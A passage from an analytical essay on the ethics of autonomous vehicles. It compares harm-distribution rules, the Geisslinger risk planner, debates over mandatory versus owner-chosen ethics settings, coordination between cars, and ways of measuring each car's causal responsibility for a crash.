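The rule of least total harm gives everybody a priority weight of 1. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, used it to design a steering controller for a car that must hit either a barrier or a group of pedestrians. The controller estimates how far the car's front would crumple against the barrier and how fast it would strike the pedestrians. It converts both into harm scores on a common scale and takes the path with the lower score. In one simulated run, the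 car brakes from 20 m/s with 10 metres left and still hits at 17.3 m/s, so braking alone removes little of the danger. The number of people in the car affects the choice of path, so two coordinating cars would have to exchange occupant counts.

Equal treatment can mean two things. In the weaker sense, nobody's harm counts for more because of who they are, which is compatible with minimizing total harm. In the stronger sense, used in the table, people's risks should be as close to equal as possible. The calculation adds up the differences in risk between each pair of people.

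Protecting the worst-off means judging each plan only by what happens to the person who would suffer most under it. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, and Derek Leben has proposed an algorithm for driverless cars based on it. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, tested it on a car that can go straight on, with a 90 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60 per cent chance of killing each of three passers-by. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the car goes straight and 1.8 if it swerves. Under Leben's rule the car should still swerve, because then nobody faces more than a 60 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. A person who did not know which of the four they would be would face a 22.5 per cent chance of death if the car went straight and 45 per cent if it swerved. They consider the rule easier to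 defend when the plans differ in how serious the injuries would be, for example when either one person would lose the use of both legs or three people would each lose the use of one. They call even that conclusion very debatable.

A car that puts its own occupants first gives them a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0, or one much lower than 1. Under this rule, both cars choose the shoulder. The last rule reduces the weight of whoever created the danger. If A caused the emergency by pulling out too late, and the rule halves the weight of A's passenger, braking in the lanes is slightly better than using the shoulder. If the cyclist was riding without lights where bicycles are banned, halving the cyclist's weight makes the shoulder much more attractive.

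The rules also differ in how much risk of hitting a cyclist on the shoulder they allow. With these numbers, least total harm allows B to use the shoulder if the chance of hitting a cyclist is below about 26 per cent. Own occupants first allows it at any probability. The worst-off rule, if it ignores probability, forbids it if there is any chance of a cyclist. A car could hardly drive by that rule alone, because somebody might be hidden on almost any stretch of road.

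In the original case neither car had detected the cyclist, so the cyclist's row, the third in the first table, was missing. Without it, the total risk is 0.03 for the shoulder and 0.24 for the lanes. Four of the five rules select the shoulder, so the choice among those four made no difference to the cyclist. Strict equality selects the collision because it gives each passenger a risk of 0.12, while the shoulder gives them unequal risks of 0.01 and 0.02, but it is hard to see whom that would benefit.

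### A planner that combines the rules

Because each rule gives odd results on its own, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined several of them in working software. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories and calculates the risk that each one creates for every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
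3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that is not empty.
4. The car follows the cheapest of these for one time step, and the planner starts again.

Risk is again the probability of a collision (*p*) times the harm (*H*). A neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain that prediction is, which gives *p*. For the harm to road user A in a collision with B, the planner first estimates the sudden change in A's speed. It divides the closing speed *u* according to mass, like the harm function for cars braking in a line, but it also covers collisions at any angle *α*:

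$$u^2 = v_A^2 - 2v_Av_B\cos\alpha + v_B^2 \qquad\qquad \Delta v_A = u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

Here *m* and *v* are the masses and speeds. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 94 per cent of the speed change and the car about 6 per cent. A second formula converts the speed change into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

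The result represents the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The model excludes age, gender and every other personal characteristic, as well as property damage. For each person, the planner keeps the highest risk at any moment along the trajectory.

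The maximum acceptable risk can settle a decision before the planner weighs the options. In one example from Geisslinger and colleagues, overtaking two cyclists would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them, however much time it loses. If the limit were 0.15 in the running case, the shoulder plan would fail because it puts the cyclist at 0.16, while braking in the lanes would pass at 0.12. If every trajectory fails, the planner compares only their risks and ignores comfort and travel time. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to decide how much risk it accepts in exchange for mobility, and they do not propose a value for the limit themselves.

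The cost of a trajectory's risk then combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - w_BJ_R$$

*J<sub>B</sub>* is the average risk over all the people involved. *J<sub>E</sub>* is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. *J<sub>M</sub>* is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1. Harm lies between 0 and 1, so a higher power shrinks this term, which compensates for the fact that it does not account for probability. *J<sub>R</sub>* subtracts part of the risk of people responsible for the danger. The weights *w* set how much each principle counts.

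In the running case, with all the weights and *γ* at 1 and the responsibility term left out, the shoulder plan scores 0.063 + 0.100 + 0.800 = 0.963 and the lane plan scores 0.080 + 0.080 + 0.300 = 0.460, where lower is better. The greatest-harm term accounts for almost all of the difference. Without it, the plans would score 0.163 and 0.160. Equal weights therefore do not give the principles equal influence, because greatest harm produces much larger numbers than average risk. Whoever sets *γ* affects the cyclist as much as whoever sets the weights.

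The responsibility term depends on three factors. A road user who breaks traffic rules receives a share of responsibility, which the planner estimates by mapping where each person could legally and physically go. Motor vehicles receive a small share regardless of their behaviour, because their mass makes them dangerous to others. A vehicle that had more room to avoid the collision, such as the rear car in a rear-end crash, also receives a share. The share never reaches 1, so the planner never disregards anyone completely.

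The 2022 text contains two errors in this part. It prints *J<sub>B</sub>* a second time where *J<sub>R</sub>* belongs, and it divides the average risk by the number of people but not the responsibility term. With three people, putting anyone whose share of responsibility exceeded one third in *more* danger would then lower the total cost. An engineer who copied the formula as printed could therefore build a car that tries to increase a responsible person's risk without benefit to others. Geisslinger and colleagues plainly intend the opposite, since they explain that the planner should never do this.

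They acknowledge, citing the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, that even a correct formula would be hard to apply, because a car's sensors cannot tell whether a pedestrian ran into the road out of carelessness or to escape an attacker.

### What the simulations show

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic in the United States, Europe and China and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not calculate risk. They gave the principles equal weight but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

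Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of people. Both planners that calculated risk reduced it for everybody. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risk under the ethical one. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner lowered the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it raised the risk to the car.

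The accidents in the simulator support this less clearly, because total harm to people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk model. The first result also favors the ethical planner by design, because it was measured with the same risk estimate that the planner was built to reduce.

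In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) put similar costs into a program that learns to drive by trial and error. They trained it on 1,300 traffic recordings from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. One version counted the risk to everybody, using average risk, equality and greatest harm, and another counted only the risk to its own car. Both had to keep their accumulated risk cost below a set limit. The baseline was a simpler learning program with no risk cost.

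| Program | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Own risk only, strictest limit (0.6) | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Everybody's risk, strictest limit (0.6) | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Own risk only, loosest limit (1.0) | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Everybody's risk, loosest limit (1.0) | 0.099 | 0.031 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that considering others also protects the car itself. Their results support this at the strictest limit, but at the loosest one the selfish version had the lower risk to its own car. The differences between the two versions are also small compared with the variation between scenarios, since the figures of 0.071 and 0.099 have standard deviations of 0.074 and 0.070. Both versions differ much more from the program with no risk cost, so including risk at all seems to have mattered more in these tests than whose risk was included.

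In one scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The baseline programs tried to squeeze past. The version that counted everybody's risk stayed behind the cyclist, although it wasn't programmed to give cyclists special priority. The tests assumed that the car always had the positions of nearby cyclists, so they cannot show how the program would have treated the cyclist on B's shoulder.

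### Should every car have the same settings?

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller have argued that the state should impose the same ethics settings on all cars. Their argument treats private choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does what is best for themselves and everybody ends up worse off. It has seven steps:

1. In some emergencies, somebody will be hurt whatever the cars do, and nobody knows beforehand which position they will be in.
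2. People choose settings mainly to improve their own chance of survival.
3. One person's choice has no effect on what the others choose.
4. Whatever the others choose, a person is safer in a car that puts its own occupants first.
5. People therefore choose that setting. Even those who would have accepted a sacrifice to save a greater number change their minds once selfish drivers take advantage of them.
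6. When everybody has done so, more people die, and each person's own risk is higher than if all cars had minimised harm.
7. Nobody can correct this by changing one car, so the government has to require a common setting.

Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a student presentation of their article, relays an example with three people in two cars. Each person is equally likely to be in any place, and one car must be sacrificed. If both cars minimise deaths, one person dies. If both protect their own occupants, an average of 1.5 people die, because one death and two deaths are equally likely.

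We can extend the example to a full payoff table for one person, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna. Suppose that chance determines which car's program gets its way. The table gives Johanna's probability of dying in such an emergency:

| Johanna's car | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect their own occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protects its own occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

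In both columns, Johanna does better with the selfish setting. Everybody else faces the same table, so all of them end up at 1/2, although they could all have had 1/3.

The result depends heavily on the first step. If every car carried one person, one person would die under either setting, and the common rule would save nobody. The result also depends on people changing places. In this example, somebody who always drives alone would have a 1/2 risk of dying if everybody were selfish, and would certainly die if every car minimised deaths. A person who never travels by car gains from a common rule that counts people outside, but does not get to choose a setting.

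Gogoll and Müller summarise their common setting as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" The prisoner's dilemma supports any common rule that leaves everybody safer than if everyone chose selfishly, so it does not by itself establish this one. A rule that gives some priority to the worst-off might qualify.

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both common and personal settings. He accepts that selfish settings would increase deaths, and that a car which sacrifices strangers to save its owner treats them merely as means. But he thinks a common setting imposed by the state does the same when it sacrifices a few people to save more, and that it takes a moral decision away from the individual. He thinks a majority vote would not help, because majorities can be wrong about what is right. He also compares the common setting with a lottery in which the state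 kills healthy people to provide organs for the sick. The lottery might save lives in each case but still do more harm overall because of the fear it caused.

The organ comparison seems weak, because people on the road already face the danger, and a common rule that worked would reduce it for most of them. The objection about treating people as means is more serious, and a lower death toll does not answer it. Bracanović concludes that cars should have no programmed rule for choosing one life over another. That would prevent a maker from listing preferred victims, but the car would still have to steer, and Geisslinger and colleagues point out that motion planning distributes risk at least implicitly. Without an explicit rule, that distribution would remain and be harder to inspect.

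### The case for letting owners choose

Contissa and colleagues defend an "ethical knob", a control that lets the passenger decide. Its simplest form has three positions: altruistic, impartial and egoistic. Since real outcomes are uncertain, they also describe a continuous version. The passenger sets a number *x* between 0 and 1 as the weight of their own life, and a third party's life gets the weight 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and chooses the action with the lower result.

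Suppose that *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 70 per cent, going straight would score 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

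Contissa and colleagues give several reasons for leaving the choice to the passenger. Human drivers already make this choice in an emergency, and the law often excuses those who save themselves. If makers chose the setting, competition for customers would push them to favour passengers. If the state imposed an impartial setting, people might refuse to buy the cars, and more people would then die in crashes that safer driving would have prevented. They cite surveys from 2015 in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that protects its passengers. Most also disapproved of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths.

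The main objection to the continuous knob is that it allows very selfish settings. At *x* = 0.95, a car would accept the certain death of a pedestrian to avoid a 10 per cent risk to its passenger, since 0.05 × 1 is less than 0.95 × 0.1. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would allow this and want courts or regulators to limit how selfish the setting can be. They also expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. Higher premiums would discourage these settings and so weaken the prisoner's dilemma, but they would also let wealthier owners pay to shift risk onto strangers.

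The knob suits car B better than car A. B's owner could at least read about the settings before choosing one. A's passenger has hired a robotaxi for a few minutes, and the operator would probably choose one setting for everybody who rides in it. Because the passenger wouldn't have chosen the setting, much of the argument based on the driver's freedom to decide wouldn't apply.

### Cars that arrive with different rules

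If makers, owners or countries choose different settings, two cars may have to agree on a manoeuvre while judging it by different criteria. Mariani and colleagues identify this as the difficulty that coordination adds to ethical decisions. Cars on a collision course may have to decide which one leaves its planned path for a less safe one, and cars from different nations may have different ethical guidelines built in.

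Two cars' programs can select different plans, as in this example with invented numbers. Under plan P, car A's passenger has a risk of 0.10 and car B's has a risk of 0.02. Under plan Q, the risks are 0.03 for A's passenger and 0.08 for B's. If the cars reach no agreement, each passenger has a risk of 0.20. A's program minimises total risk, so it selects Q, which has a total of 0.11 compared with 0.12 for P. B's program minimises only its own passenger's risk, so it selects P.

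Either plan is better for both passengers than no agreement. If N has programmed B to reject every plan except the one that is best for B, A's program will accept P, because a total risk of 0.12 is still far below 0.40. A's passenger then bears more than three times the risk they would have had under Q, because A's program takes both passengers' risk into account. M would notice this in its crash figures and might program its own cars the way N did. When two such cars met, neither would give way, and both passengers would face the 0.20 risk that coordination was supposed to prevent.

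Conflicting settings can distort a negotiation even when each is defensible on its own. The existing message formats do not help, because they leave each maker to decide how to evaluate proposals. Makers could keep their own rules for cars acting alone but be required to use a common rule for coordinated manoeuvres. Alternatively, a roadside unit could apply a single rule to both cars, though somebody would still have to choose that rule. Mariani and colleagues see no universally shared code of ethics on which to base it.

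### People who have no part in the agreement

Giving both cars the same rule would not necessarily protect the cyclist. In the first example of this section, if each car puts its own occupants first, both choose the shoulder, because that plan reduces the risk to A's passenger from 0.12 to 0.01 and to B's from 0.12 to 0.02. The plan puts a risk of 0.16 on the cyclist, who has no say in it. Two cars that consider only their own passengers will choose such plans whenever they can shift the danger to a bystander.

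Agreement is normally some evidence that an arrangement is fair, because people can refuse what harms them. Here the agreement covers only the people in the cars, so its fairness to the cyclist needs separate justification. The cars would have to take the cyclist's risk into account even though the cyclist sends no messages and cannot reject a proposal.

In 2017, the ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister wrote in its ninth rule that those who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. As Bracanović quotes it, the report also says that human lives must not be "offset" against each other and that it is impermissible to sacrifice one person to save several. Cars may not distinguish between old and young or between disabled and healthy people. The commission allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries, which is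 different from letting a car select a particular victim because the total would be lower. The blog econlife goes too far when it reads the report as a simple instruction to minimise harm.

If A and B had detected the cyclist and chosen the shoulder anyway, they would have come close to what the commission prohibited. Neither car had detected the cyclist, so the more relevant question is whether their makers should have allowed a plan that used a shoulder neither car could fully see. Who counts as uninvolved is also debatable, because a cyclist on the road takes part in traffic but adds far less danger to it than a car does.

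The report prepared the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) examines how much the trolley problem influenced the commission and describes the Act's treatment of such dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group advising the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing how much harm each category of road user suffers with how much time it spends on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5 per cent of time on the road but 15 per cent of deaths, for example, regulators could require makers to show how their cars reduce the imbalance. Cars might slow down near cyclists or give them more space, even if that left less space for other road users. The group would allow this only if total harm to those others did not rise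 above its current level. It presents the measure as correcting an existing inequality and denies that it values cyclists' safety more highly than other people's.

The same condition could protect people outside a network, although Bonnefon and colleagues do not apply it to negotiated manoeuvres. A coordinated plan would then be acceptable only if it left bystanders no worse off than if the cars had never exchanged messages. A strict version would rule out the shoulder plan when there is a 20 per cent chance that a cyclist is there, because the alternative puts the cyclist at no risk. It would probably also rule out some plans that spare a car full of people but expose one pedestrian to a tiny risk, so a workable version would need a threshold like the one in the Geisslinger planner.

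The European group declines to define the right outcome for each unavoidable crash. It accepts a car's behaviour by default if the car followed the group's principles throughout the events leading to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. For A and B, this shifts attention from the moment of agreement to the seconds before it, including the cars' speeds and following distance.

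### Whether dilemmas mislead

Many of these arguments started from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed. A runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids have objected that this is a poor model for driverless cars. The person at the switch knows exactly what each choice will do, but a car has to act on probabilities. Many people also decide in advance how a car will behave, rather than one person deciding alone and on the spot. Finally, the puzzle leaves out who is responsible for the situation, which nobody can ignore after a real crash. Johannes Himmelreich has argued that ordinary situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view, deserve more attention than rare dilemmas.

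The Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, asked people around the world whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and it helped draw public attention to such dilemmas. Respondents tended to favour humans over animals and younger people over older ones, though the strength of these preferences varied between cultures. Li and Okhrin repeat the main criticism, that rare and extreme cases draw attention away from the everyday decisions that determine how safe a road is. Programming cars to follow the popular preference for saving the young would also conflict with the German ban on distinguishing by age.

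These objections are convincing against the trolley problem's assumptions of certain outcomes and a single decision-maker, but they do not remove the need for priority weights. Giving a cyclist more room, Goodall's everyday example, involves the same comparison of one person's risk with another's, although it normally ends without a crash. The EU group accordingly treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management, and adds that it may be hard to tell when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma.

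The everyday approach can also account for the cyclist in the running case, which a trolley problem cannot do because it lists all the potential victims at the start. A planner can assign a small probability to a person being present but undetected by its sensors, for instance on a shoulder that cyclists often use or behind a parked van. If the makers of A and B had done this, the calculation would have given the cyclist some weight without needing a message from them. The makers would also have had to decide how often a car should brake or slow down for people who turn out not to be there.

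## Measuring how much each car contributed to a crash

Before a crash, cars apply a rule for dividing risk. Afterwards, somebody has to work out each car's causal responsibility, or how much difference it made to the outcome. Lawyers and computer scientists have devised tests for this, some of which produce a number for each car. Most of the tests compare what happened with something that did not happen, and the choice of that alternative greatly affects the answer.

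### The simple test and its repair

The usual starting point is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the crash would not have happened without it. In the running case, B would not have hit the cyclist if it had stayed in its lane, so B's swerve counts as a cause. Whether A's message was also a cause depends on what B's program would have done without it. The message was a cause if B would have braked in its lane, but not if B would have taken the shoulder anyway.

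The but-for test fails when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the damage. Suppose two people throw stones that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either stone alone would have broken it. Since the bottle would have broken with either stone missing, the test implies that neither throw caused the damage, which cannot be right. The same problem could arise if car A and a roadside unit both sent B a message to take the shoulder, and B's program would have acted on either message alone. M could blame the roadside unit, the unit's operator could blame A, and each could correctly say that its own message made no difference.

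In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a fix. An act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. To apply the test, we choose a set of conditions that were actually present, including the act, and that together guarantee the outcome. The act is a cause if the remaining conditions no longer guarantee it. One stone in flight is sufficient to break the bottle, so we can choose a set that leaves out the other stone. Without the first stone, nothing in that set would break the bottle, so the throw is a cause. The other throw is also a cause, because we can choose a set that includes only the second stone. A clap while the stones were in the air is not a cause, because any set that guarantees the outcome with the clap also guarantees it without.

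This test handles the duplicate messages, but it counts many things as causes. The cyclist's presence on the shoulder passes as easily as B's swerve does. The test gives only a yes or no for each possible cause, so investigators need a measure of degree to compare how much each one contributed.

### Two cars at a snowy junction

A method for calculating degrees comes from Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They start from Wright's test and illustrate their method with two driverless cars that approach a junction in the snow, one heading west and the other north. Each can brake or not. If the westbound car brakes, it still has a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop. The northbound car has a 60 per cent chance. The calculation assumes that the cars collide only if neither stops, which gives these probabilities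 of a crash:

| | Northbound car brakes | Northbound car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound car brakes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Westbound car does not brake | 0.6 | 1 |

In the main example, neither car brakes, so they are certain to crash. The best they could have done was to brake together, which would have left a probability of 0.12. The calculation starts from there and changes one car's action at a time, from braking to not braking. How much each change adds depends on which car changes first:

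| | Added by the westbound car | Added by the northbound car |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound car changes first | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Northbound car changes first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. It suits this purpose because two agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent that makes no difference gets nothing. The shares also add up to exactly what the agents could have avoided, here 0.64 + 0.24 = 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because the snow could have caused a crash even if both had braked. The westbound car accounts for about 73 per cent of the avoidable part.

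The shares depend on what the cars did, not on luck. If both brake and slide into each other anyway, both shares are 0. If only the northbound car fails to brake, its share is 0.08, and if only the westbound car does, its share is 0.48. When only one car fails to brake, the yes-or-no test would not identify any cause among the cars' actions, because one car's failure to brake does not guarantee a crash.

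### Why the car with better brakes gets the larger share

The westbound car gets the larger share because braking would have achieved more in its case. It had an 80 per cent chance of stopping, compared with 40 per cent for the northbound car. When neither car brakes, the shares follow a simple formula, where *p* is each car's probability of failing to stop:

$$D_{\text{west}} = \tfrac12\,(1-p_{\text{west}})(1+p_{\text{north}}) \qquad D_{\text{north}} = \tfrac12\,(1-p_{\text{north}})(1+p_{\text{west}})$$

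Suppose the maker of the northbound car fits better brakes, which fail only 20 per cent of the time. If neither car brakes, each share is now ½ × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.48. The northbound car's share has doubled from 0.24, although the car behaved as before. Its maker might reasonably object to the car getting a larger share because it has better brakes.

The car's share falls to 0 as soon as it brakes, so the share measures the failure to use good brakes. Having good brakes doesn't count against a car that uses them. Mu and Najib similarly think it reasonable for a car that could have stopped with certainty to carry more of the responsibility if it did not reliably brake. The share seems fair as a measure of unused ability.

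The calculation is less fair as a way of charging makers, because it takes the brakes as given. If courts or insurers divided costs by these shares, a maker whose cars sometimes failed to brake would pay less per crash if it had also fitted weak brakes. One remedy is to count the choice of brakes as one of the maker's actions. If the northbound car could have had brakes that fail 20 per cent of the time, the best achievable crash probability was 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both shares come out at 0.48 even though its actual brakes were weak. Somebody would then have to decide which earlier choices count and what equipment a maker should have fitted.

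The method also works for the running case. Suppose B was certain to hit the cyclist if it took the shoulder. A could have proposed that both cars brake in their lanes, and B could have refused the shoulder. Either would have spared the cyclist, so each car's share is ½. But if B's program would have taken the shoulder whatever message A sent, A's share is 0 and B's is 1. Investigators would need to find out how B's program behaves when A sends a different message or none.

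The shares also depend on which vehicles the calculation includes. Suppose it includes the parked van that had detected the cyclist, and that a broadcast from the van would have kept B on the road. Any of the three vehicles could have prevented the injury, so each gets a share of ⅓. A and B each had a share of ½ before the van was included, though neither did anything differently.

### Counting the options that a car removes

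Shapley shares require a probability for every combination of actions, and on a real road nobody has those. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, proposed counting safe moves instead. An agent (a car, robot or pedestrian) has some causal responsibility for another agent's path if it reduces the number of moves that the other can make without a collision. The score is:

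$$\text{score} = \frac{n_{\text{normal}} - n_{\text{actual}}}{n_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here *n*<sub>actual</sub> is the number of safe moves the affected agent has, given what everybody else is doing, and *n*<sub>normal</sub> is the number it would have if the agent under examination had made its normal move instead. A score of 1 means the agent under examination left the other no safe moves. A negative score means it left the other more safe moves than normal, which George and colleagues call courteous. They call a positive score assertive.

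They tested the score in a simulated grid, where each agent can stay put or move up to four cells in one of four directions. In one example, two cars stand in a single lane. If the rear car stays put, the front car has six safe moves: it can back up one cell, stay put, or move forward one to four cells. If the rear car moves forward one cell, the front car has only five safe moves because it can no longer back up. The rear car's score is therefore (6 − 5)/6 ≈ 0.17.

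The score measures how much others restrict an agent's options before it responds, so a score above zero does not mean that a crash occurred. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from cells to continuous movement and examines an agent caught between two others. One approached it from behind and scored 0.2, while the other crossed in front of it and scored 0.1. These scores were the same whether the middle agent slowed down and collided with the one behind, accelerated and collided with the one in front, or avoided both.

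Slowing down can also be the assertive choice. In another of their examples, two agents were on crossing paths. One scored 0.1 towards the other if it slowed down and −0.2 if it accelerated, because accelerating cleared the way sooner. In the running case, A's half of the plan was to brake, and its score for braking would depend on whose path it was blocking.

### Agents that remove nothing alone

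The problem of the two stones also arises here. In one of George and colleagues' 2025 examples, two agents accelerate towards a stationary agent from opposite sides, leaving it no safe move. Yet each approaching agent scores 0, because if either had behaved normally, the other would still have hit the stationary one.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, solved this by scoring groups. The formula stays the same, but *n*<sub>normal</sub> is now calculated with every member of the group making its normal move. In their main example, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and one of the pedestrians block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still have blocked those moves, so each scores 0 individually, but the group score counts the two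 moves they remove together.

Testing every possible group takes a lot of computation, because each additional agent doubles the number of groups. George and colleagues therefore first identify the agents that remove options on their own and the smallest groups that do so together, then check whether any other agent adds to the effect. In the robot example, individual scores showed that the robot restricted three of the pedestrians, while the group method showed that it helped restrict all seven. In simulations of three traffic patterns, with 250 cases of each, these group effects were most common when agents crossed a junction aggressively, and they declined as the agents moved further apart.

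The method closes what George and colleagues call a causal responsibility gap. This gap is narrower than the responsibility voids philosophers discuss, which also involve knowledge, intention and wrongdoing.

Group scoring still misses A's contribution in the running case. Suppose the cyclist would have had ten safe moves if B had stayed in its lane, but had only two once B steered onto the shoulder. B scores (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8 towards the cyclist. A scores 0 because it braked in its own lane and blocked none of the cyclist's moves. Adding A to the group leaves the score at 0.8. A contributed by sending a message, but the method counts only physical movements. In their 2023 paper, George and colleagues suggest that the score could guide debate about a car that swerves to avoid one vehicle and hits another. It could show that A restricted B and that B restricted the cyclist. Somebody would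 still have to connect the two scores by examining why B chose the shoulder.

### What counts as normal

All these scores depend on the normal move, for which George and colleagues use the term *move de rigueur*. In the example of two cars in one lane, the rear car moves up one cell, which leaves the front car with five safe moves. Changing only the assumption about what the rear car should normally do gives these results:

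| Normal move for the rear car | Front car's safe moves if the rear car behaves normally | Score for moving up one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 6 | 0.17 (assertive) |
| One cell forward | 5 | 0 |
| Two cells forward | 4 | −0.25 (courteous) |

The same movement, with both cars in the same positions, can change from assertive to courteous depending on which move is assumed to be normal. The right assumption depends on the road. Staying still is normal in a car park but not on a motorway. The 2026 study of groups assumes throughout that staying still is normal, so its results would need checking before anybody applied them to fast traffic.

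In the running case, the result could depend entirely on this assumption. B scores 0.8 if we assume that a car normally stays in its lane. If we assume instead that a car in danger normally carries out an agreed escape, the cyclist has two safe moves in both the normal and the actual case, so B scores 0. An agent that makes its normal move always scores 0 towards everyone else.

George and colleagues limit this freedom by requiring normal moves to be consistent, meaning that nobody would collide if everybody made their normal move. If a cyclist on the shoulder normally keeps riding, B's escape cannot count as normal, because it leads to a collision. But a lawyer for N might argue that cyclists normally keep off that shoulder. The normal moves would then be consistent again, and B's score would return to 0. The score therefore depends on a judgment about where the cyclist should have been.

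Mu and Najib avoid this difficulty by comparing each car's action with the best available way to prevent the crash. Their standard is stricter, since a car can behave normally and still get a share of the responsibility. It also assumes that investigators know the best action and that the car could have taken it.

### Fault as a broken rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, instead assigns fault using a fixed set of rules for driverless cars. Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance technology, proposed it in 2017. If a crash happens, only cars that broke the rules are at fault. *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles using Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules*, by Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, describes the aim of RSS as avoiding blame rather than avoiding every accident. For example, a car waiting at a red light cannot always prevent another from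 hitting it from behind, but it can make sure that it is not at fault.

Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *eRSS-RAMP*, list its five principles:

- Do not hit another car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way if others have not given it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another one.

RSS turns the principle about hitting cars from behind into a minimum following distance. The rear car has to be able to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can and the rear car is still accelerating when this happens:

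$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the time that the rear car needs to respond. During that time it may accelerate at a rate of up to *a*. It then brakes at *b<sub>r</sub>* or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *b<sub>f</sub>*. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. (Lin and colleagues print *v<sub>f</sub>* without the square, which must be a slip, because the term would then not be a distance.)

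The three cars braking in a line provide a worked case, with car 3 (20 m/s, a delay of 0.8 seconds, braking at 6 m/s²) behind car 2 (18 m/s, braking at 7 m/s²). If car 3 might be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the danger appears, the minimum distance is:

$$d = 16 + 0.64 + 38.88 - 23.14 \approx 32.4\ \text{m}$$

Car 3 was only 10 metres behind, so under RSS it is at fault if it runs into car 2, however hard car 2 braked. Car 2's braking would also count as a cause under a counterfactual test, because gentler braking would have prevented the collision. RSS is simpler to apply and encourages cars to keep their distance, but it gives car 2 no reason to account for the people behind it when it brakes.

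### The rules for cars that cooperate

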